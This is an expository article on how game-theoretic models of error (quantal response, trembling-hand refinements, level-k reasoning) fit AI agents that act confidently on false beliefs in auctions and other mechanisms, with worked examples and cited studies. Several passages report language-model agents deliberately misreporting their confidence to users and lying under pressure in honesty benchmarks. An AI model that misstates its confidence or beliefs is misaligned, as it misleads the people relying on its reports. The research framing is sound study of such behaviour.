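# Designing incentive schemes for AI agents that err confidently rather than strategically

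## What it means for an AI agent to err confidently

An AI agent is a program, today usually one that runs on a large language model, that takes actions on behalf of a person or firm, called the deployer. Agents bid in auctions, submit rankings, trade in prediction markets and make forecasts. Many of their mistakes are confident errors rather than careless slips or calculated lies. In a confident error, the agent acts as if sure of something false, with no intent to mislead. For example, an agent may misread a contract, take the wrong figure for the right one, and then act sensibly on that figure. The deployer bears the loss.

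Game theorists have three standard ways to model imperfect players. In quantal response models, mistakes are random and become less likely the more they reduce the player's payoff. In trembling-hand refinements, mistakes are vanishingly rare slips. In level-k models, mistakes come from wrong beliefs about how far ahead the other players think. All three predate language models, and it is not obvious that any of them describes an agent that has misread a contract, or that the usual guarantees of auctions and payment schemes hold once such agents take part.

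### Games and mechanisms

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and numerical payoffs that measure how well each player does under every combination of strategies. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so no player can gain by changing only its own. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may randomise.

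Equilibrium play can be delicate, because what is best for one player hangs on what the others do. A dominant strategy is free of that problem: it is at least as good as any other, whatever the other players do. (Nash's own definition of dominance was stricter and required a higher payoff in every case. Auctions need the looser one, since many different bids lead to the same result.)

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' reports or actions into outcomes and payments. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the study of mechanisms began with the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who pictured them as communication systems in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. Participants may send false messages. For example, a farmer who wants a shared drainage system may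 pretend not to care about it, hoping to pay less. Theorists are therefore interested in strategy-proof mechanisms, in which reporting the truth is a dominant strategy. They generally assume that participants know the truth, even though they may not report it.

### One auction, with and without a misreading

*Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (Vickrey, 1961) proposed the second-price auction, the best-known strategy-proof mechanism for selling a single item. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

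Suppose three firms each send an AI agent to bid for a licence, which is worth 40 to firm A, 25 to firm B and 20 to firm C. If all three bid honestly, A wins, pays the second-highest bid of 25 and gains 15. None of them could have done better by lying. A's bid determines whether A wins but not what it pays, so a different bid would change nothing unless it fell below 25, in which case A would lose its profit of 15. B could win only by bidding above 40, and would then pay 40 for something worth 25 to it. In general, an agent can only lose profitable wins by bidding below its value or add unprofitable ones by bidding above it.

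Now suppose B's agent misreads a document. The licence runs for five years and is worth 5 a year to B, but the agent thinks it runs for nine years. It sincerely concludes that the licence is worth 45 and bids 45.

| | Honest bids | B's agent misreads and bids 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | A | B |
| Price, which is the seller's revenue | 25 | 40 |
| A's gain | 15 | 0 |
| B's gain | 0 | −15 |
| Value of the licence to its new owner | 40 | 25 |

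B has lost 15, although its agent thinks it has made 5. The licence has gone to B, which values it 15 less than A does, so the combined loss to all parties is also 15. The seller collects 40 instead of 25, so a seller who also writes the rules has no financial reason to catch this kind of mistake.

The size of the error matters less than whether it puts B's bid above or below A's. A bid of 4,500 would have had the same result as 45. If the agent had valued the licence at 39, B would have lost nothing, and A would have borne the cost by paying 39.

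The auction is still strategy-proof, since an agent that believes the licence is worth 45 can do no better than to bid 45. But it may not give the item to whoever values it most, because that depends on bidders being right about their own values. Vickrey listed "errors in evaluation" among the problems that second-price rules would fix in the usual first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. He was right if he meant misjudging rivals, but when a bidder misjudges the item, the second-price rule can cost it more. Vickrey showed that when three bidders' values are drawn uniformly from the same range starting at zero, each bids two thirds of its value in the first-price equilibrium. B's agent, believing the licence is worth 45, would then bid 30 and beat A's 26.67, and B would lose 5 rather than 15. The licence would still go to the wrong bidder, but bidding below the believed value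 would reduce B's loss.

### Four ways to arrive at a bad bid

Someone who sees only the number 45 cannot tell where it came from, and it could be a lie. A lone bidder gains nothing by lying in a second-price auction, but a seller can gain. Vickrey worried about a "shill" who slips in a late bid just under the top one. A shill bid of 39 would cost A another 14. A false report that an agent makes because it expects to gain is a strategic misreport, and AI agents do make them. *The Confidence Game* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language-model agent was told its true probability of being correct on each task and chose what confidence to signal to a user. The agent misreported across the whole range of conditions, mostly in one direction. Ignorance of the odds cannot explain this, because the agent had been told them.

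The bid could also have been a slip. In the US auctions of mobile-phone spectrum, one bidder meant to offer $200,000 and entered $200,000,000, according to the textbook chapter *20.4 Vickrey Auction*. The chapter plays down such errors under second-price rules because the price goes badly wrong only if two bidders slip at once. But a single slip can still change who wins. If B's agent types 250 instead of 25, B wins, pays 40 and loses 15, just as it did after the misreading.

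In the first-price version, an agent can also bid badly because it guesses wrong about its rivals. A's agent might assume that nobody else will bid more than 15, bid 16, and lose a licence worth 40 because B bid 16.67. Under second-price rules, a bidder doesn't need to guess what its rivals will bid.

That leaves a false belief about the facts, such as the length of the licence or the rules of the auction. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran second-price auctions with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, choosing these older models because they still make plenty of errors. Each agent wrote a short plan before bidding. The most common plan was to "bid just below my value to keep a profit margin", which is sound advice for a first-price auction. Where a plan named a dollar amount, the bid matched it almost perfectly (correlations of 0.97 to 0.99),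 so most of these errors were not made in carrying out the plan. This looks a good deal like a false belief about the rules, although a written plan may not faithfully record what the model computed. Such an error may also not show in the result, since A's agent would still win and still pay 25 if it bid 38 on this logic.

People also err confidently. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, Cason and Plott (2012) asked subjects to name a selling price for a card worth $2 in cash, under rules that made $2 the best answer. Many named other prices, in patterns that economists had often read as evidence of unusual preferences. Cason and Plott traced these errors to misunderstanding of the rules. Later experiments reproduced the result but found that confusion with a first-price auction could not account for all of it, so showing that players hold a false belief does not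 establish which false belief they hold.

Researchers can try to distinguish an AI agent's errors from its lies by asking what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 language models by first pressuring each one to say something false, then asking about the same point several times in neutral terms. It treated a consistent answer to the neutral questions as the model's belief, a working definition that doesn't depend on any view about minds. A statement that contradicts the belief is a lie, while a belief that contradicts the facts is an inaccuracy. Across 27 models, more training compute was associated with higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and lower honesty (−0.60). These models are now dated, but if accuracy can rise while honesty falls, fixing one problem won't necessarily fix the other.

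An agent can also be both strategic and mistaken, as when it lies for gain because of a false belief about the rules. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents submitted rankings under several matching rules. Misreporting often got them a better match under the Boston mechanism, but often left them worse off under EADA, a more complicated rule. The researchers could not tell whether the agents that misreported under EADA had misunderstood the rules or had been too clever.

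The source of an error matters to a designer because different sources need different remedies. If the payments are changed so that lying is no longer profitable, an agent that lies for gain has no reason to continue. Confirmation screens, or an open auction in which the price climbs slowly, can address slips. Second-price rules make guesses about rivals irrelevant. None of these remedies works on B's agent, because it already believes that it is doing its best. If every value were multiplied by ten, it would bid 450. A fine for bidding above the item's true value would not deter it either, because it is sure that the value is 45 and does not expect to be fined. Money can still influence the deployer, who might pay for a second reading of the contract or switch to a better agent, but the deployer has to suspect a problem before the agent bids.

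### Three questions for any model of error

Anyone who adopts a formal model of error assumes, knowingly or not, an answer to three questions: whether mistakes become rarer as the losses they cause grow, whether mistakes are independent across agents, and whether the agent knows it may be wrong.

A misreading can make an agent as ready to make a large mistake as a small one, because the agent weighs imagined payoffs. This violates payoff-monotone play, in which a player never chooses an action with a higher expected payoff less often than one with a lower payoff. Payoff-monotone play formalises the expectation that costly mistakes are rare because people check large sums twice. If the licence were worth 30 to A, B would lose 5 by bidding 45. If it were worth 44 to A, B would lose 19 with the same bid, but B is equally ready to make it in both cases.

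Higher hypothetical stakes do not seem to make current models more careful. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, play a simple two-player game with base prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000. Raising the prizes tenfold changed no model's average choice frequency by more than 4.4 percentage points. No real money changed hands, which weakens the test. The models did respond to relative payoffs, though. When Foster raised a single prize, those that reasoned before answering readily pursued it, even though the equilibrium gave them no reason to.

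It matters whether agents' errors are independent, because in a second-price auction the other bids limit what a mistaken winner pays. B overpaid, but only up to A's sound bid of 40. If C's agent runs on the same model, reads the same document and also arrives at 45, the price rises to 45, and the winner loses 20 if it is B and 25 if it is C. Suppose each agent misreads one document in ten. Both err together one time in a hundred if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if they always misread the same documents. The textbook point that two bidders would have to err at once is therefore much less reassuring when the agents share a model.

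AI agents can share many of their errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on questions about common misconceptions, and found a correlation of 0.70 between the errors of any two copies. By a standard formula, *N* forecasters with error correlation ρ are equivalent to *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. The ten copies were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a thousand copies would still be equivalent to about 1.4, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ. Mixing models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.40, but mixing may help less with larger models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 forecasting questions.

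Some of this agreement could simply reflect how hard the questions are. Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that two models that both fail on hard questions and succeed on easy ones will agree more often than chance predicts, even if nothing else connects them. This objection matters more for the remedy than for the harm. If a contract is so badly drafted that every model misreads it, B and C will still overbid together, but buying agents from different suppliers will not help.

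*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares automated graders, including a decision model called Jev. On 84 items that Jev had got wrong with the most confidence, language-model judges gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with the roughly 50% that their usual behavior would have predicted. Human graders had disagreed about many of these items, so "wrong" is sometimes debatable, but the judges also gave Jev's wrong answer on items where the humans were unanimous.

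The remaining question is whether the agent knows that it may be wrong, and in the auction we can calculate how much this matters. Suppose B's agent assigns probability *p* to having misread the contract, in which case the licence is worth only 25. The licence's expected value is then 45 − 20*p*, which is what a risk-neutral agent should bid. Once *p* exceeds one quarter, the bid drops below 40 and A wins. Moderate doubt is therefore enough for the licence to go to the right bidder, although A still pays more than it should.

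Agents seem to doubt their own work too little. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 software-repair tasks to three leading models of the time, then asked a fresh copy of the same model how likely the finished work was to be correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73% against a true success rate of 35%, Gemini 3 Pro's 77% against 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5's 61% against 27%. The estimates also barely separated correct work from incorrect work, scoring between 0.51 and 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A designer therefore couldn't fix them just by lowering them all.

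A model's internal activity may still show doubt that its output does not. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used the internal activity of small Qwen and DeepSeek models to predict whether agents running on them would succeed, and their predictions were better than those of methods that look only at the output. A deployer who runs an open model could check such a signal before submitting a bid, but an auctioneer could not, because they see only the bid.

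## Mistakes as random noise: quantal response and the trembling hand

People who judge which of two lights is brighter are seldom wrong when the difference is large, but do little better than chance when it is tiny. Mathematical psychologists built a theory of choice on this pattern, in which mistakes become rarer as the difference between the options grows. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) brought the idea into game theory, with payoffs in place of brightness. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), players choose better actions more often than worse ones, and take into account that their opponents do the same.

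### The logit formula

Most applications use the logit version of QRE, in which a player chooses action *a* with probability

P(*a*) = exp(λ*u*(*a*)) / Σ exp(λ*u*(*b*))

Here *u*(*a*) is the expected payoff of action *a*, given how the opponents play. The sum runs over every action *b* available to the player. The precision, λ, measures how sharply choices respond to payoffs. When λ is zero, every exponential equals 1, so the player picks each of *n* actions with probability 1/*n*. As λ goes to infinity, the probability of the best action goes to 1.

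One way to derive the formula is to suppose that the player misjudges each action's payoff by a random amount and then picks the action that looks best. The misjudgements must average zero, be independent across actions and players, and all come from the same extreme-value distribution, which must not change when the payoffs do.

With two actions and a given λ, the probability of a mistake depends only on its cost. If the worse action pays *c* less than the better one, the player chooses it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(λ*c*)). At λ = 1, a player makes a mistake that costs 1 about 27% of the time, and a mistake that costs 5 about 0.7% of the time. A mistake that costs 15, like firm B's overbid for the licence, happens about once in 3.3 million choices.

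These figures depend on the unit of account, because λ is measured per unit of payoff, such as per dollar. Rewriting the same game in cents multiplies every payoff by 100, so λ has to fall from 1 to 0.01 to leave the predictions unchanged. But if the prizes actually become 100 times larger and λ stays at 1, the predicted mistakes almost disappear.

In a game, each player's expected payoffs depend on the other players' choice probabilities, which in turn depend on their own expected payoffs. A QRE is a fixed point, a set of probabilities at which every player's formula holds at once. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that one always exists.

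A cut-down version of the licence auction shows how this works. Suppose that C bids 0, that A (which values the licence at 40) can bid only 40 or 0, and that B (which values it at 25) can bid only 25 or 1,000. Let A be honest with probability *x* and B with probability *y*. Honesty is worth 15*y* to A on average, because A earns its profit of 15 only when B is honest too. It is worth 15*x* to B, which avoids paying 40 for the licence whenever A bids 40. A QRE therefore has to satisfy

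*x* = 1 / (1 + exp(−15λ*y*)) and *y* = 1 / (1 + exp(−15λ*x*))

At λ = 0.1 the only solution is *x* = *y* = 0.757. If A were certain to bid honestly, B would do so 82% of the time, so A's mistakes make B err slightly more often by reducing what B loses from a mistake. In some games the feedback is much stronger. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, mention versions of the "traveler's dilemma", in which two players name claims and the lower claim largely determines what both receive. The logit equilibrium puts almost all choices at the high end of the range, although the Nash equilibrium is at the low end.

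As λ goes to infinity, logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria, but not necessarily all of them. The cut-down auction has one Nash equilibrium in which both firms bid honestly and another in which B bids 1,000 and A bids 0. Since honesty never pays less than the alternative, each firm bids honestly at least half the time in every QRE, and as λ grows the probabilities converge on the honest equilibrium.

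### Why a misreading does not fit the formula

Suppose B's agent misreads one contract in ten, and when it does, it bids 45 instead of 25. A always bids its true value. The table compares the agent with a logit player that chooses between the same two bids.

| A's bid | B's loss if it bids 45 | Logit player's error rate, λ = 0.1 | Misreading agent's error rate | λ that would match the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
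| 30 | 5 | 38% | 10% | 0.44 |
| 40 | 15 | 18% | 10% | 0.15 |
| 44 | 19 | 13% | 10% | 0.12 |
| 400 (all values and bids times ten) | 150 | 0.00003% | 10% | 0.015 |

The logit player makes fewer mistakes as the loss grows, while the agent's error rate stays the same. An analyst could fit a λ exactly to any single row, but each row would need a different one. The fitted λ multiplied by the loss is always about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9, since the agent is right nine times as often as it is wrong). The fitted λ therefore measures only the agent's error rate and can't be used to predict its behavior at other stakes.

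A defender of the formula could apply it to the payoffs the agent believes in. After the misreading, B's agent thinks that a bid of 45 will earn 5 and a bid of 25 will earn nothing. With λ = 0.1, it bids 45 about 62% of the time. If every value is ten times larger, the imagined profit is 50, and the agent makes the corresponding overbid 99.3% of the time. In this version, higher stakes make the mistake more likely, and so does higher precision, which improves play in the ordinary model.

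Measured in true payoffs, this violates payoff-monotone play, because the agent prefers the bid that loses money on the contract it misreads. The violation is easy to miss in pooled data because the agent still bids honestly nine times out of ten across all contracts, which looks like ordinary noise. The only sign is that the error rate doesn't fall as the stakes rise. If a contract were so confusing that the agent misread it more than half the time, the violation would also show in the raw frequencies.

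### Trembles that shrink to nothing

Long before QRE, game theorists used mistakes for a different purpose, to choose among Nash equilibria. The second-price auction has some very bad ones. Suppose B bids 1,000 for the licence while A and C bid 0. B wins and pays nothing, so it cannot do better. A could win only by bidding more than 1,000 and paying 1,000 for a licence worth 40 to it, and C is in the same position. No firm can gain by changing only its own bid, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the seller earns nothing and the licence goes to a firm that values it 15 less than A does.

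The equilibrium is odd because a bid of 40 would never do worse for A than a bid of 0, and might do better. Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfection (1975) formalizes this objection. *Empirical equilibrium* (Velez and Brown, 2019) gives a convenient form of the definition. It starts with a pattern of play in which every player gives every action some positive probability, but at most ε to any action that is not a best response to the others' trembling play. An equilibrium is perfect if it is the limit of such patterns as ε shrinks to zero.

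To apply the test to the cut-down auction, suppose that B means to bid 1,000 but slips and bids 25 with some tiny probability δ. When B slips, a bid of 40 earns A 15, so bidding 40 is better for A than bidding 0 by 15δ on average. This gain is positive for every δ above zero, so A's bid of 0 is never a best response and is ruled out in the limit. Similarly, if A slips and bids 40 with probability δ, bidding 1,000 instead of 25 costs B 15δ on average. In the full auction, where the firms can name any whole number up to 1,000 and ties are broken at random, trembles that reach every bid make honest bidding strictly better than any alternative, so the honest equilibrium is the only perfect one.

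Selten's test doesn't require larger mistakes to be rarer than smaller ones. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) adds that requirement. If one action has a lower payoff than another, the player must choose it at most ε times as often. Suppose ε is 0.01 and one mistake loses 1 point while another loses 5. The player can make the first at most 1% as often as the best choice, and the second at most 0.01% as often. Unlike in the logit formula, only the ranking of the losses matters, so a mistake that loses 1.01 points would also have to be at least a hundred times rarer than one that loses 1.

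Neither test describes how anyone behaves. Theorists use trembles to check whether an equilibrium depends on players being infallible, and they do so by letting the probability of a mistake shrink to zero. An agent that misreads one contract in ten is nowhere near that limit, and nothing makes its error rate fall towards zero. Honest bidding survives trembles, but that result doesn't show how much money a firm loses when its agent makes large, persistent mistakes.

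Researchers have sometimes used a tremble with a fixed rate to describe behaviour. Goeree and colleagues cite an experiment McKelvey and Palfrey published in 1992, whose analysis included errors unrelated to payoffs. A fixed tremble is closer to a misreading, because the error rate does not fall as the stakes rise. But a random slip could produce any bid, whereas B's misreading produces 45 every time.

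Trembles also fail to describe people, for a different reason. A perfect equilibrium never includes a dominated action, such as A's bid of 0, however small the resulting loss. Velez and Brown point to a long series of experiments in which people facing strategy-proof mechanisms persistently chose dominated actions, and to similar findings in field data on career and school choice. Their refinement keeps every Nash equilibrium that payoff-monotone play can approach, so it allows a dominated action as long as it isn't chosen more often than the action that dominates it. People who are careless about small losses may meet that condition, but B's agent does not when it has misread a contract.

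### Can any behaviour refute QRE?

QRE became popular because it fitted experimental data much better than Nash equilibrium did. But *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that, without strong restrictions on the errors, QRE can match any behaviour in any one game, provided that players choose every action at least occasionally. This remains true if the errors must either be independent across actions or share the same distribution. QRE rules out some behaviour only when both restrictions apply.

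Suppose that one action pays 1, another pays 2, and a player chooses the worse one 90% of the time. Errors that average to zero, as the theory requires, can produce this behavior. Suppose the error on the better action is always zero, while the error on the worse action is +2 with probability 90% and −18 with probability 10%. The worse action then appears to pay 3 nine times out of ten, so the player chooses it 90% of the time.

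The same construction describes B's agent fairly well. One time in ten, the misreading adds 20 to the apparent payoff of bidding 45, which turns a loss of 15 into a gain of 5. The other nine times, the noise subtracts 20/9 (about 2.2), which keeps the average error at zero. The agent then bids 45 exactly one time in ten. In its most general form, QRE can therefore accommodate confident errors, but only because it can accommodate anything, and the analyst has to know what the misreading was before specifying the noise.

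Haile and colleagues concluded only that fitting QRE to a single game is a weak test, not that QRE is wrong. Goeree and colleagues responded in 2005 with *regular* QRE, which places four conditions directly on the choice probabilities. Every action has a positive probability. The probabilities change smoothly as payoffs change. Raising the payoff of one action, with the others held fixed, makes the player more likely to choose it. And the player chooses actions with higher expected payoffs more often than those with lower ones. The last condition excludes the perverse player. B's agent can meet it, since across all contracts it bids honestly nine times out of ten, but it fails the third, because making honesty more profitable does not make it bid honestly more often.

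They used a version of matching pennies to show that the conditions yield testable predictions. Row chooses Up or Down and Column chooses Left or Right. Row gains 1 from Down–Right, loses 1 from either mismatch, and receives an amount *X* from Up–Left that the experimenter can vary. Column gains 1 from a mismatch and loses 1 from a match, whatever *X* is. In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Up exactly half the time regardless of *X*, because that keeps Column indifferent. In any regular QRE, Row plays Up more often as *X* rises. With *X* = 9, Row must choose Up at least half the time and Column must choose Left between one sixth and one half of the time, which leaves only a sixth of all possible pairs of choice probabilities. The region permitted with *X* = 0 touches this one only at the point where both players choose each option half the time.

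Other games constrain the theory much less. In a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always has a higher payoff than cooperating, QRE can explain any cooperation rate below 50%. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, concede that this is "some empirical content, but not much", but consider the objection irrelevant in practice because virtually all applications assume independent and identically distributed errors. That answer is reasonable for laboratory data on people but less reassuring for AI agents. A misread contract raises the apparent payoff of every winning bid by the same 20, so the errors on different bids are not independent, and the assumption that gives QRE its empirical content fails.

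The other remedy, which Haile and colleagues favoured, is to compare several games while holding the distribution of errors fixed. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum did this in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2016), with 96 students and four card-matching games that differed only in Row's payoffs. In Nash equilibrium, Row plays each of three cards a third of the time in all four games. But when the prize for matching on the joker rose from 30 points to 55, Row players increased their use of the joker from 38% to 44%. Column players, who lose when both sides choose the joker, cut their use of it from 37% to 20%, close to the Nash prediction of 18%.

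Row responds in the direction that QRE predicts. Melo and colleagues then tested whether the whole set of changes was consistent with *any* fixed distribution of errors, logit or otherwise. The test clearly rejected QRE on the pooled data. When students were tested individually, more than half passed, which Melo and colleagues took as a sign that people differ considerably. But each student played a given game only 10 or 20 times, which also made it much harder for the test to reject QRE for any one student. The test also assumes that players are risk-neutral, and it could reject QRE just because they are not.

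### How well QRE fits people

Human play is the natural benchmark for AI agents, and QRE has matched it well, though some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. In a 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues compare the logit formula, with λ = 0.4, to two experiments by Russell Cooper and coauthors. In a prisoner's dilemma, Nash equilibrium predicts no cooperation and the formula predicts about 22%. Players cooperated 20–25% of the time in the later rounds. In a "battle of the sexes", each player either insists on a preferred outcome or gives way. The symmetric Nash equilibrium predicts that players give way 25% of the time, and QRE predicts about 40%. They did so 37% of the time. Goeree and colleagues warn that there is no general reason to expect a λ that works in one experiment to work in another.

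QRE can also correctly predict the direction of an effect that Nash equilibrium gets wrong. In a volunteer's dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one person pays a cost. With a benefit of 0.8 and a cost of 0.2, the symmetric Nash equilibrium implies that the chance of nobody volunteering rises from 12.5% in a group of three to 22% in a group of twelve, because each person relies more on the others. In the laboratory, the chance fell steadily over the same range. QRE can explain this because noisy players volunteer some of the time however large the group, so a larger group is more likely to include at least one volunteer.

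The formula does worse when the stakes change. Friedman (2022) proved in *Stochastic Equilibria* that if any regular QRE, not just the logit version, is to explain the usual departures from Nash equilibrium, its predictions must change noticeably when every payoff is multiplied by a constant, or when a constant is added to every payoff, or both. Yet several experiments, including some with matching pennies, betting games and public goods games, found no effect of multiplying payoffs. Others found effects, mainly when the increase was very large and the game required several steps of reasoning.

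Friedman's alternative puts the noise in players' beliefs instead of their actions. Players are randomly mistaken about what their opponents will do, but respond perfectly to what they believe. Multiplying every payoff by ten changes neither the beliefs nor the best responses to them, so behaviour stays the same. The two models fit about equally well within a set of games at similar stakes, but the belief model fits better across games at different stakes. So when Foster raised hypothetical prizes tenfold and the six language models barely reacted, they departed from logit QRE with a fixed λ, but not necessarily from human behaviour.

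In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test, with far more games than any earlier one. They collected 93,460 choices by 4,673 people in 2,416 two-by-two games, without feedback between games. They scored each theory on a scale where 0% means predicting no better than random choice and 100% means predicting as well as a neural network trained on the data. Nash equilibrium scored 24%. A model that combined logit noise with risk aversion and one step of strategic reasoning scored 82%, though only part of that improvement came from the noise.

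Letting the amount of noise differ from game to game closed most of the remaining gap, and a version that also had two steps of reasoning reached 96%. People were noisier in games that were harder to think through, for example because the best choice involved awkward trade-offs. A single λ per player is therefore too simple, even for humans. An AI agent whose fitted λ varies between games is not unusual, but to fit the agent with the misread contract, λ would have to vary in exact inverse proportion to the stakes.

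Logit QRE also assumes that each player's errors are independent of everyone else's, which may be too strong. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) relaxed this assumption in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* and obtained a much better fit to human play in twelve well-known laboratory games. Their preferred model has a separate slack parameter for every action of every player. In a two-by-two game, that makes four parameters to fit only three independent frequencies. Such a flexible model would be expected to fit better, so the improvement is weak evidence that people's errors are correlated. There is much more direct evidence of shared errors among agents that run on the same model.

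People also seem to have some sense of when they are likely to go wrong. In a follow-up with 500 new games, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues asked participants after each choice how certain they were that it was their best decision. Participants were less certain in more complex games, where choices were also noisier. The correlation was modest, at 0.24, but it suggests that people feel some doubt when they make this kind of mistake. The coding agents in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, reported nearly the same confidence in work that failed as in work that succeeded.

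## Mistakes as false beliefs: level-k reasoning and its alternatives

In the quantal response and trembling-hand models, players have accurate beliefs about how their opponents behave but still choose badly some of the time. In another family of models, players choose optimally given their beliefs, but those beliefs are false. The best known of these is level-k reasoning, which grew out of a simple guessing game.

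### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to a target of two-thirds of the average. Since the average cannot exceed 100, the target cannot exceed 66.7. If everyone sees this and picks no more than 66.7, the target cannot exceed 44.4, and repeating this reasoning lowers the limit toward 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0.

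Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 people for a prize of 20 German marks (about $13). In the two-thirds version, first guesses averaged 36.7 and nobody picked 0. Nagel's explanation was that people reason a few steps and then stop. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others at all, and picks 50 on average. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and picks two-thirds of 50, which is 33.3. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and picks 22.2. In general, a level-*k* player picks 50 × (2/3)^*k*, which gets ever closer to 0. (The exact best response is slightly lower, because a player's own guess counts towards the average. With 15 players it is 32.6 at level 1, but Nagel saw no sign that anyone made this correction.)

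Almost half of the first guesses were close to the level-1 or level-2 number, with few in between. At most a tenth were at level 3 or higher. The best guess would have been about 25, so two steps of reasoning were roughly right, and a level-5 player, who picks 6.6, would have done worse than a level-1 player. Guesses fell when the same groups played three more rounds, but people did not reason more deeply. The most common depth, measured from the previous round's average, was still two steps.

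It is odd for a player who can reason five steps to believe that everyone else takes exactly four. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed a milder version of this mistake. Their step-*k* player knows the relative numbers of players at all lower steps, and is wrong only in thinking that nobody else reasons as far as it does. The share of players at step *k* follows a Poisson distribution, *f*(*k*) = e^(−τ) τ^*k* / *k*!, where τ is the average number of steps. Values of τ between 1 and 2 accounted for behaviour in nearly 100 games. With τ = 1.5, a step-2 player thinks that 40% of the others are at step 0 and 60% at step 1, so it expects an average of 40 and picks 26.7.

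| Steps of reasoning | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess (τ = 1.5) | Share of players (τ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 on average | 50 on average | 22% |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33% |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 | 25% |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 | 13% |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 | 5% |

Guesses in the cognitive hierarchy model level off near 22.3 instead of falling to 0. The predicted group average is 33.5, and two-thirds of that is 22.3, so the deepest thinkers in this model guess correctly.

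Results vary a good deal between groups. In the data that Camerer and colleagues compiled, chief executives averaged 37.9, a group of 80-year-olds 37.0, US high-school students 32.5, and readers who entered newspaper contests 23.0. Game theorists averaged 19.1, so even among them a player who picked the equilibrium number would normally have lost.

### Certain of a wrong picture

Level-k comes closer to confident error than random noise does, because every player above level 0 is certain of a false belief about the others. Camerer and colleagues write that such players believe, "incorrectly and overconfidently", that others are thinking less than they are. Suppose a market has room for 40% of the firms that might enter it. A level-1 firm expects half of them to enter at random, so it stays out. A level-2 firm is sure the market will be empty, so it enters. A level-3 firm is sure the market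 will be full, so it stays out. Each firm would make the same decision again, because the decision follows from its beliefs rather than from chance.

Higher stakes don't make these mistakes rarer. If the prize in the guessing game were a hundred times larger, a level-1 player would still pick 33.3, because neither the belief nor the best response to it would change. Any two level-1 players also make the same mistake for the same reason. In both respects they resemble B's agent, which misread its contract and bid 45 for a licence worth 25.

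People may think harder when more is at stake. In a version of the guessing game with an equilibrium of 72, Camerer and colleagues estimated about twice as many steps of reasoning for people playing for $4 a round as for people playing for $1. But only 14 people played for the higher prize.

Level-k players know the facts, the rules and their own values, and are wrong only about how far their opponents reason. Under second-price rules, guesses about rivals are irrelevant, so B's agent would bid 45 at level 1, 2 or 10. Thinking harder about A and C would not correct its misreading of the contract. An analyst could explain the bid by shallow reasoning only by putting the agent at level 0, as if it had picked a number at random.

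Level-k models also cannot explain mistakes about rules. Many language models in Zhu, Shah and Parkes's experiment seemed to treat a second-price auction as a first-price one, and that mistake does not come from reasoning too few steps about rivals.

### How much level 0 decides

A guess of 30 is a little over one step from 50, but almost exactly three steps from 100, the starting point for ruling out guesses that can't win. An analyst therefore has to decide where a player's reasoning starts before inferring its depth from the guess. Nagel tested this by changing the target to four-thirds of the average. Reasoning that starts at 100 then stays at 100, while one step from 50 leads to 66.7. The median first guess was 66, which is good evidence that players start from 50.

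Few games offer such a clean test, and Camerer and colleagues call random choice at step 0 "a placeholder assumption". They make it partly for convenience, because it gives every choice some probability. If a model gives zero probability to a choice that somebody makes, its likelihood is zero however well it predicts everything else.

The assumption about how level-0 players behave can determine the result. Suppose three players each choose between a safe option that pays 0.4 and a risky one that pays 1 if all three choose it and nothing otherwise. If level-0 players choose at random, a level-1 player expects a 25% chance that both others will choose the risky option, so it chooses the safe one, as does every higher-level player. But if level-0 players choose the risky option 70% of the time, that chance rises to 49%, and players at level 1 and above all choose the risky option.

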